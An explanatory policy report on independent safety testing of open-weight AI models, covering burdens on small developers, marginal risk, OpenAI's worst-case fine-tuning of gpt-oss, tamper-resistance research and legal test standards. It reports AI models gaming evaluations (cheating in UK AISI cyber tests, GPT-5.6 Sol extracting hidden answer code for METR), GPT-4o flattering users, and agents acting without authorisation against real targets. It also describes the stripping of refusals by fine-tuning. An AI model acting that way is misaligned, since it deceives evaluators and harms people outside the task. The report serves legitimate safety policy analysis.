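# Independent safety testing of open-weight AI models and its burden on small developers

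## What is being proposed, and who would be tested?

Independent safety testing of an AI model means that someone other than the developer checks what the model can do, especially whether it could help people carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Some of the largest developers now want the law to require these checks. OpenAI asked the US Congress in September 2026 for mandatory testing protocols and independent assessment, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since shown lawmakers a draft bill that would require developers to let independent evaluators review their models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*.

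Both companies have general-purpose models in mind. A House bill that the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026) published in July defines these as models trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Companies with billions in revenue develop such models, but so do start-ups, universities and small teams, and some developers publish theirs for anyone to download. A requirement designed for OpenAI or Anthropic may not suit these other developers.

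### Weights, and what "open" means

A general-purpose model consists largely of weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through a service, as Anthropic does with Claude and Google with Gemini. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek's R1, have weights that the developer has put online (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

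People often call these models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that a fully open-source model also has public code, data and methods. Many "open" releases leave out the training data or part of the code, so outsiders can change the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for safety because they are enough to repurpose a model. Anyone who has them can remove the developer's safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Licence terms do little to stop this. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models anyway.

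If problems appear after release, a company with a closed model can block certain requests, close an account or withdraw the model, but a developer who has published weights cannot do any of this for copies already downloaded. Safety therefore depends more on testing before release when a model is open-weight.

### Who counts as a third party

Bommasani and colleagues sort testers by their relation to the developer:

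- **First-party testing** is the developer's own. Anthropic tests Claude under its Responsible Scaling Policy, an internal rulebook that commits the company to release only models that pass its safety tests.
- **Second-party testing** is the work of a contractor. Anthropic hired the firm Gryphon Scientific to build tests and evaluations for its systems.
- **Third-party testing** comes from a body that neither developed the model nor depends on its developer. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, did this in July 2026 when it measured how far the hacking abilities of open-weight models trail those of closed ones.

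El Comercio's *Crece la preocupación por la seguridad de la IA en EE. UU* compares AI with car safety, where the US road-safety agency puts dummies in cars, drives the cars into walls and publishes the results.

An outside body needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed model. Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations* describes one such case, in which the company let the non-profit Alignment Research Center evaluate its systems. Testers can download an open-weight model without the developer's help, but only once it is available to everyone else too. A test meant to inform the decision to release the model therefore still needs the developer's cooperation.

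The line between a contractor and a third party is less firm than it appears in the definitions. Bommasani and colleagues want evaluators to have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not affect the evaluator's independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*. Under the stricter definition, an evaluator paid this way is a second party.

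### The regime Anthropic proposed in 2024

The draft bill grew out of a fuller design in Anthropic's *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (March 2024). In 2023 Anthropic had already urged the US government to require outside red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, before developers release advanced systems. It wanted auditors who could carry out "robust but lightweight" assessments (Anthropic, 2023).

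The regime would cover only the models that take the most computing power to train and would exempt the vast majority of AI systems. Developers would first run a fast, automated screen on their own models. The screen would cover a wide range of dangers and lean towards false alarms, on the reasoning that a needless second look does less harm than a missed danger. Only flagged models would go on to a slower examination, probably led by human experts who try to draw out the model's best performance, a process known as elicitation.

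DualChem is a recent example of automated testing. Scale AI, a data company, built this set of 600 chemistry questions with CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models (CAISI until autumn 2026), and ran it on roughly 30 models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Once such a set exists, testing another model takes little work. Expert elicitation has to start afresh with each model, and the two-stage design is meant to keep it to a minimum. Its weak point is that the developer runs the screen. If the developer does so carelessly, the model may never reach the experts, so the design relies heavily on the outside parties that Anthropic wanted to audit companies' testing procedures.

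The law would require only a small set of tests, in areas where companies have poor incentives to police themselves and where the gain in public safety outweighs the burden. Anthropic's first candidate was national security, where tests would check whether a model can meaningfully speed up the making of biological weapons or carry out complex cyberattacks. Governments would run some of these tests because part of the relevant knowledge is classified. Private firms could run others, much as accountants audit company books, and universities could set up testing programmes. Developers would first do practice runs to find out whether the tests worked and whether an outsider could validate them. Countries might later agree to recognise one another's results.

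Anthropic wanted the tests scoped so that passing them would not disadvantage small companies, but it did not specify a size limit or a price. It warned that tests that were easy to administer but inaccurate would achieve nothing of substance. It also warned that an approach that "accurately measures safety but is hard to administer" would risk "creating a testing ecosystem that favors companies with greater resources" and making it harder for smaller developers to take part.

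Anthropic would be one of the companies with greater resources. It sells access to closed models, which compete with open-weight models, and it called itself "not an impartial actor" on the question of what developers should be free to publish. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly power, thinks many of the safety concerns at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are sincere. He also told Tom's Hardware, in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, that these companies lack strong defences against cheaper rivals. A commercial motive is a reason to look closely at where the costs would fall, though it does not make the proposal wrong.

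Anthropic's later framework (2026) would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Such a developer would test for four dangers: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would also have to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator within six months of the law's enactment. Anthropic concedes that a mature supply of such evaluators does not yet exist.

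### Four kinds of small developer

A developer is "small" here if its resources are small relative to the cost of the test. These developers differ a good deal, and a crude rule shows how. Suppose a legislature barred developers from releasing a general-purpose model until an outside body had tested it for cyber and biological dangers, at the developer's expense.

**A start-up that trains its own model** would mainly struggle with the money and time that testing takes. The work involved depends on the model and hardly at all on the owner's revenue, so a fee that Anthropic would barely notice could use up a substantial share of a start-up's funding before it has sold anything. The rule otherwise suits a start-up, which knows what went into the model, holds the weights until launch, and can postpone the launch if the test finds a problem.

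**A university or non-profit group** has no sales from which to recover the fee. It may publish weights so that other researchers can inspect them. An evaluator might find such a group easier to work with than a company, because open-weight developers have on average disclosed more about how they build their models, as Bommasani and colleagues note. But the group would have trouble meeting duties that continue after release, because once it has posted its weights it has no service to monitor and no accounts to close. Slater (2026) points out in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that lawmakers tend to assume one company builds a product, controls its distribution and can govern how it is used downstream.

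A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, say to draft contracts, never saw the original training and may know little about it. If the testing duty falls only on the original developer, nobody checks the altered version. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safeguards through small, seemingly harmless changes that standard evaluations often missed. If the duty falls on everyone who alters a model, there are too many models to test. Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025. One tester spending a working day on each would need about 900 years. Any workable rule has to define how large a change makes a new model.

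**A small team with a highly capable model** differs from the other three, which have a claim to relief because testing may cost more than their models put at risk. This team's model may be as dangerous as a large company's, but an exemption based on size would still cover it. A threshold based on training compute, the other common yardstick, can miss it too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scores the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 at 148 on an index of general capability and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, although GPT-5 took about eleven times as much compute to train. Kimi K2.5 took roughly 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which puts it below the 10^25 line in Anthropic's framework, while GPT-5 is well above it. Epoch labels the GPT-5 compute figure speculative, and Kimi's developer, Moonshot, is not a tiny team.

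Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may fall, and that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. But a capability threshold is circular, because somebody has to test a model to learn whether the law requires testing it. The cheap automated screen in the 2024 design could solve this problem if small developers ran it too, but the design's narrow scope would exempt most of them.

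### How close open-weight models are

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. These questions would matter less if the lag were years. Epoch's October 2025 estimate was an average of three months and 7 points, so its figures do not show the gap narrowing over the past year, although commentators, including Hedlin, often describe it that way.

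The lag also varies by skill. Hedlin reports that UK AISI put it at four to seven months for hacking, one of the abilities a safety test would check for. A later estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months. On any of these figures, if only closed models were tested, a dangerous ability found in one would appear within a year in an untested model that anyone can download.

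### Two tensions

More accurate testing tends to cost more. A question set is cheap but may miss capabilities that a determined expert could draw out of the same model, and the expert's time is the expense a start-up or university laboratory can least afford. Governments can change who pays or exempt some developers, but each exemption leaves some models untested, and a small budget does not reliably mean a less capable model.

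Safety is also in tension with open release. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter in summer 2026 asking policymakers to address the risks of open weights with targeted measures rather than sweeping restrictions, according to Slater. Some signatories have a commercial interest in open models, since Nvidia sells the chips they run on and Microsoft is among the cloud companies that can host them for paying customers. Anthropic did not sign, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported, but the company says it opposes a ban and wants the same mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. OpenAI signed the letter and asked Congress for mandatory testing within the same few months, so the two positions are compatible, at least in principle. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to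 China’s Open AI Models* goes further and proposes that American developers get antitrust protection to cooperate on security and, in return, publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. Whether testing would enable or block open release in practice depends on what a developer must do when an open-weight model fails, because a closed model that fails can still be released with tighter controls.

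## What must a test show when anyone can alter the model?

A company can correct a closed model even after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its chat models. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the old one. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it published four months later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's downloads from Hugging Face at more than 3 million a month.

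### What changes at release

A developer who keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but releasing them can't be undone. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this difference as a defining feature of open-weight risk. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM open-weight models, so it comes partly from a company whose releases it would cover. The difference affects how sure a tester needs to be. Postponing the release of a harmless model deprives users of it for some months, whereas a harmful release is permanent. Later corrections do little, since a repaired version reaches only the users who choose to install it.

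The developer of an open-weight model may also never learn of misuse, because the model runs on the user's own hardware. Requests to a closed model pass through the company's servers, where the company can check who its customers are, look for patterns of abuse and trace an incident to an account.

Closed models usually run behind filters that screen what users ask and what the model answers. A developer can publish such filters along with the weights, but users can leave them out. A tester who keeps the filters on therefore learns only how the model behaves for users who also keep them.

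Fine-tuning can also remove the refusals that developers train into a model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their refusals removed, and that hundreds of altered versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. Only one person needs the skill to make such a version, because everyone else can download the result. Hardware is a more lasting obstacle, because people who download an altered model avoid the retraining but still have to run it. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so they expect the danger from these models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers.

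People can remove a model's refusals, and they can also add abilities by training it on specialist material, connecting it to a search engine or giving it software tools. Testing therefore has to cover the whole range of versions that somebody could cheaply make from the weights. That range depends on the attacker, so a tester has to assume a budget, skill level, training data and set of tools. A verdict of "safe" holds only for attackers no stronger than the assumed one.

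Tse and colleagues recommend that developers of open-weight models respond at lower levels of measured ability than developers of closed models, because monitoring and restricted access cannot reduce the risk after release. Their list of risks that open release makes worse covers misuse and accidents. They leave out loss of control over AI systems, one of the four dangers in Anthropic's framework, because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse.

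### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

A dangerous ability does not by itself settle whether to publish, because attackers may already be able to get the same help elsewhere. Marginal risk is the difference that the release makes:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release

Testing the model helps to estimate the first term. The second requires a judgement about what an attacker would otherwise use, and that judgement can change the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices planning an attack get 10% of the necessary steps right with a search engine alone, 30% with the best open-weight model already available, and 40% with a closed model whose safeguards they have bypassed. With a new open-weight model, they get 35% right. The release then adds 25 points compared with the search engine, 5 compared with the best existing open-weight model, and nothing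 compared with the closed model.

The closed model is the most lenient of these baselines, and it assumes that attackers can keep their access. If the company notices the abuse and repairs the weakness, the 40% no longer applies, but the open model's 35% remains. Existing open-weight models are a more natural baseline because they cannot be withdrawn either, but that baseline rises with every release. If each developer may add 5 points to the last model, six releases take novices from 30% to 60% without any release failing the test. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, warn of this and want developers to weigh absolute risk as well, meaning what a model makes possible whatever the alternatives. A developer might also argue that its release only brings the risk forward a few months because a rival will soon publish something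 comparable, but if every developer may argue this, no release counts as adding risk.

The first term must also include what the release does for defenders. Tse and colleagues point out that security teams can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own systems to find vulnerabilities and respond to attacks. Anthropic doubts that wide access will generally favour the defence. It argues that in biology, an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a countermeasure takes years. It wants testing before release to settle such questions. A capability evaluation can supply only part of the answer, because it measures what the model can do, not whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

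Casper and colleagues think it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones. Until this is clearer, much depends on who carries the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues would open a model only with credible evidence that developers can mitigate its risks. Tse and colleagues start from the benefits of openness, which they think may outweigh the added risk, and weigh the two at each stage. A law that referred to marginal risk without setting a baseline or assigning the burden of proof would leave the developer to decide both.

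### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the finished model refused unsafe requests. One of OpenAI's results shows how little refusal rates reveal about what a model can do once someone alters it. On a set of long questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing and made it better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

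OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions. The first is whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model to the level OpenAI calls High, in biology and chemistry or in cyber. The second is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. The High threshold in biology is itself relative, since it means that a model gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get otherwise.

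Wallace and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with technical expertise, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's training methods. Removing the refusals did not reduce the model's general ability. For biology, they then trained it on specialist questions and on searching the web, which had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work. For cybersecurity, they gave it a command line and 264 practice challenges from hacking competitions.

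They compared the altered model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below High. In biology, they also compared it with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology comparison used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to simulate an attacker getting past its safeguards.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and trailed it on the others. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It was generally the strongest of the open models, although on most tests another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before the extra training. On four further tests run by OpenAI and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the altered model was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with web access. Here too, the result depended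 on the baseline, since the release added almost nothing compared with o3 but a little compared with the other open models.

The cyber training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, no model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed most failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy use of tools, which extra hacking practice did not fix. They estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. An attacker searching published code for flaws might tolerate that many tries, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system could not.

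OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High, and the company published the weights.

The researchers did not put the other open models through the same harmful training as gpt-oss, so the comparison probably exaggerates gpt-oss's lead. The marginal risk is therefore probably even smaller than they found. The absolute risk may be higher, though, because attackers may be able to get more out of the older open models than their scores suggest. The altered gpt-oss may not have been the worst case either, since the training sets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not restore the biology texts that OpenAI had partly removed from the original training data. Most of the test questions were also harmless stand-ins for dangerous work.

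OpenAI, which had an interest in releasing the model, set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged the result. Özcan and colleagues call the comparison with existing models "a moving target" and object that nobody outside the company oversaw the decision. To repeat the tests, an outside evaluator would need training infrastructure close to OpenAI's own, which the company describes as field-leading.

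Casper and colleagues read the technical documents for ten widely downloaded families of open-weight models released in 2025, each from a different developer. Only OpenAI's documents described tests on deliberately altered versions of its models. The other developers may have run such tests without publishing them, but regulators and users have no way to tell.

### Can a safeguard survive alteration?

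If a worst-case test finds a dangerous ability, the developer can either withhold the model, which makes the test a ban in practice, or try to build a version that lacks the ability and is hard to teach it. Researchers call a model that resists such teaching tamper-resistant. They have mostly pursued tamper resistance through "unlearning", which suppresses knowledge a model has already acquired, but the results have been poor. Inventors of these defences often report that their methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same defences, even the best fail after several hundred steps, or small updates of the weights. This difference between inventors' claims and outside results is a good argument for independent testing.

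In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, tried to keep knowledge of dangerous biology out of models by screening their training text. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier then judged whether each one belonged to the topic. Screening used less than 1% of the computing power that training took. The strictest version skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (individual weights), which is small for a general-purpose model, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments).

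The researchers then attacked their filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of text related to the removed topic. These models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also did not regain the removed knowledge when fine-tuned on ordinary encyclopedia text, which undid one of the other defences.

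The attack was small in absolute terms, using about one token for every 1,800 in the original training and taking around 17 hours per run on two high-end processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They think getting suitable text would be harder. The stand-in documents and test questions they borrowed from earlier research cost over $200,000 to produce, and truly dangerous material may be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

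Filtered models can still use information that they never learned. They answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. A second defence, which scrambles the model's internal processing of the topic, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. How much this matters depends on marginal risk. If the passage is easy to find, an attacker could read it without the model's help. But human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that knows the field may likewise find and combine sources better than one that does not. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

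OpenAI's attempt at filtering was less successful. It roughly halved several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction. The different outcome may be because halving some datasets removes much less than filtering out nearly everything on a topic. Filtering also seems better at removing knowledge than at changing behaviour. For example, it has done little to stop models from producing toxic text, which requires no specialist facts.

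Work from 2026 has made the approach more precise and harder to undo, at least in small models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens, because filtering whole documents also discards useful text. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) adds active suppression, which pushes the model away from correct predictions on some of the removed documents at regular intervals during training. In tests that used medicine as a harmless topic, an attacker needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to bring a suppressed model with about a billion parameters up to the level of an unfiltered one, compared with 0.10 million when the training data was only filtered. The advantage of suppression grew with model size, from threefold in the smallest model tested to twentyfold in this one.

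Two million tokens is still only about 0.01% of the model's original training data, and on medical question sets the lead over token-level filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest attacks. Results also depend heavily on how resistance is measured. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens in these experiments, whereas O'Brien and colleagues reported resistance up to 300 million. The two teams used models of different sizes, and one measured how well a model predicts medical text while the other scored its answers to questions about dangerous biology. A law that required "resistance to fine-tuning" would have to specify the measurement, or developers could pick the one that made their model look best.

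The trend with size also appears in specialised biology models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins from the training data reduced performance on virus-related tasks more in larger models, and that restoring that performance also took more resources in larger models. The paper describes robust protection of open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

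*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of AE Studio and Anthropic, describes a model with a small detachable module for each sensitive subject. During training, what the model learns from virology papers goes largely into the virology module. Removing that module leaves a model that is much weaker in virology and about as good at everything else. A developer could therefore use a single training run to produce a full model for vetted customers and a reduced one for publication, whereas filtering the training data requires a separate run for each version.

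In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing modules worked about as well as filtering, and both became more effective as the models grew. Removing modules worked better than filtering when the developer had labelled only half of the training text by subject, which is closer to real conditions. In that case, the modular model performed on the removed subjects like an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training, and the filtered model performed like one 85% of the way through. Part of the 60% reflects a general command of language that helps on any subject.

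The fine-tuning attack in these experiments was light, at about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the lost ability. They have not tested the method on the largest models or combined it with the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They also warn that abilities that overlap heavily may be impossible to separate by any method. Cybersecurity could be such a case, since finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. Anthropic cited the work in July 2026 as a promising way to make open-weight models safer, though Anthropic is a partner in the project and the published experiments do not include an open release.

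The evidence for durable safeguards comes from models far smaller than those a testing law would target, and mostly from attacks by the people who built the safeguards. It justifies building such safeguards into large models and having outsiders attack them, but not yet letting a developer skip a worst-case test because it has filtered its training data.

### How long a result stays valid

What people can do with published weights changes over time, even though the weights stay the same. Casper and colleagues point to cases in which a little extra training and longer reasoning raised models well above their advertised abilities. Attackers may also gain better search tools and training data, and cheaper computing. If the price of computing halved every year, an attack that cost $1 million when the model was released would cost $125,000 three years later. The results for gpt-oss are already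 old in this sense. No model got through the simulated networks unaided in August 2025, but that is weak evidence about the open-weight models of late 2026, which are only months behind the best closed models at hacking.

A finding that a model adds little to what is already available tends to stay true, because later releases usually surpass the model, but a finding that nobody could do serious damage with it becomes less reliable as tools and training methods improve. Society's defences also change. Tse and colleagues count them as one of four factors in setting risk thresholds, and Özcan and colleagues suggest stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Such screening would make the same biological knowledge less dangerous.

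A tester can allow for attacks stronger than its own by setting the passing level below the point of real danger, but it has no established way to choose the margin. Research on altered models has concentrated on fine-tuning, although people can also merge models, compress them or copy one model's abilities into another. Defences that hold against one kind of change have failed against others, and testing every combination would cost too much. Casper and colleagues list choosing which attacks to test as one of 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models.

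Developers can also gather more evidence before publishing the weights, which is irreversible. Casper and colleagues describe staged deployment, in which a company first offers the model to a limited group or through its own service. It can watch how people use the model, and even let them fine-tune it, before deciding whether to publish the weights. None of the ten developers in their survey reported doing this for safety reasons. Özcan and colleagues would go further for some future models and restrict the weights to verified users and approved purposes. Those models would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense.

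Retesting is easier for a published open-weight model than for a closed one, since any evaluator with enough computing power can repeat the tests on the same weights with newer tools. A bad result comes too late to change the copies already in circulation, but defenders can learn from it what to prepare for, and the developer can learn how large a margin its next model needs.

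## Are there standards good enough to require by law?

A regulator who decides whether a developer may release a model must reach a yes-or-no answer and may have to defend it in court, whereas a researcher can publish a test result with caveats and let readers judge it. Drink-driving law illustrates what the regulator needs: a defined harm (crashes), a measurement (alcohol in the breath), a limit and a procedure for taking the sample. A second officer with a second device should also get nearly the same reading.

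A legal test of an AI model needs the same five elements. The harm must be specific enough to test, such as "helps a novice make a known virus". The measurement must track that harm, and the regulator must set the pass mark before anyone sees the score. The elicitation rules must specify the tools, computing budget and further training the tester uses, because almost any model looks harmless if the tester makes little effort. Another tester who follows the same written procedure must reach the same verdict.

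UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) described a similar goal of tying each dangerous capability to a set of tests, with thresholds defined in advance. At the time, the institute considered the science "too nascent" for outside tests to certify a model as safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes current methods as unreliable for assessing both what models can do and how they tend to behave. But some dangers are much easier to test for than others.

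### Cyberattacks

Hacking is the easiest of the main dangers to measure. UK AISI often uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to find text hidden in a target computer system. A program can score each attempt by checking whether the model found the text. Harder tests use simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps. According to AISI, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish in spring 2026. Different testers can also use the same evaluation. UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026 and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking.

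There is no agreed pass mark for hacking exercises, and setting one is difficult because nobody knows how many a model must solve to pose a serious threat. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, wants reviewers to ask whether these exercises test real offensive ability or only puzzle-solving. AISI has also found that a model's performance varies greatly between areas of hacking, so a low score in one area is weak evidence about the others.

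A model's score also depends on how much computing power the tester lets it use. AISI found that allowing more changed models' measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A pass mark therefore means little without a stated computing budget, and the regulator would have to raise that budget as computing becomes cheaper.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already asks signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation, meaning methods for drawing out a model's abilities during testing, that matches what likely misusers could do. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, checked eight developers' reports on models released in 2025 against this requirement. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported their elicitation methods, but Meta,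 xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not. Without that information, a regulator can't tell whether a model scored low because it lacks an ability or because the test failed to draw it out.

Models can also make a score unreliable by cheating. The Decoder reported that all five closed models UK AISI checked for cheating had cheated in its cyber tests, with rates ranging from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. They took shortcuts or did things the rules explicitly prohibited. NIST, the US standards agency, links this behaviour to "reward hacking", in which a model in training learns to exploit a loophole that earns a high reward. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* warns that a cheating model may appear to have an ability it lacks.

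In a hacking test, though, cheating is hard to distinguish from ability. Real attackers ignore rules, so a model that breaks out of an exercise may be demonstrating the skill the test is meant to measure. It may also have found a fault in the exercise that no real target would have. A test required by law would need a rule for such cases, and someone would have to read the run records to apply it.

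Realistic tests can also put outsiders at risk. To measure what a capable attacker could do, AISI gave models open internet access and switched off their developers' cyber filters. On 28 July 2026 its security monitoring detected data leaving a test system. The institute discovered that AI agents, meaning models acting through software tools, had taken sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. A law that required realistic cyber tests would also have to require secure facilities for them.

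Cyber testing has a workable measure, and its results are fairly reproducible if testers fix the budget and the rules on cheating. A legislature could set a pass mark now, but it would have to rely mostly on judgement.

### Biological weapons

Testing for biological harm directly would mean letting people make a weapon, so testers use proxies. The quickest are question sets on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, on which leading models outperform human experts. These sets are cheap to run and easy to repeat, but they don't show whether a model helps a novice get further in a real laboratory.

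*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their tasks modelled the making of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received no instructions and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

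The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and finished that task about six days sooner. It also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, they estimated that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (which would mean AI hindered people) to 2.62.

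Many people had expected more because models scored highly on question sets. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Novices with AI and those without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial measured something much closer to the harm than any question set does, but it would make a poor legal test of a particular model. Participants could switch between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the result can't be attributed to any one model. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a law had banned models that double a novice's odds, a model that did so would have passed nearly two trials in three. A larger trial would detect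 more, but this one already took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time.

The results also came late. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the newest model was added to the experiment. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A developer waiting for such a trial could easily have its next model ready before the results were published.

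Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst case. Participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the work and had a representative on its advisory board, but the researchers say funders had no authority over the design.

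Slow human trials could still help a legal test by calibrating faster ones. AISI suggests using human studies to find the level of ability that should cause concern, then tracking that level with automated tests. The Boston trial gives a first calibration point, and it suggests that question sets overstate how much models help novices. A pass mark based on question sets would therefore probably err towards blocking models that add little for novices. Trained biologists might get more help from the same models, but the trial gives no estimate for them.

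### Loss of control

Losing control of an AI system is the hardest harm to define. It could mean that a model evades its overseers, sabotages their work or speeds up AI research beyond anyone's ability to manage it. Testers therefore look at both what a model can do by itself and what it tends to do.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, measures ability with a "time horizon". This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure it in June for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The time horizon then depended on how METR counted such attempts:

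| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

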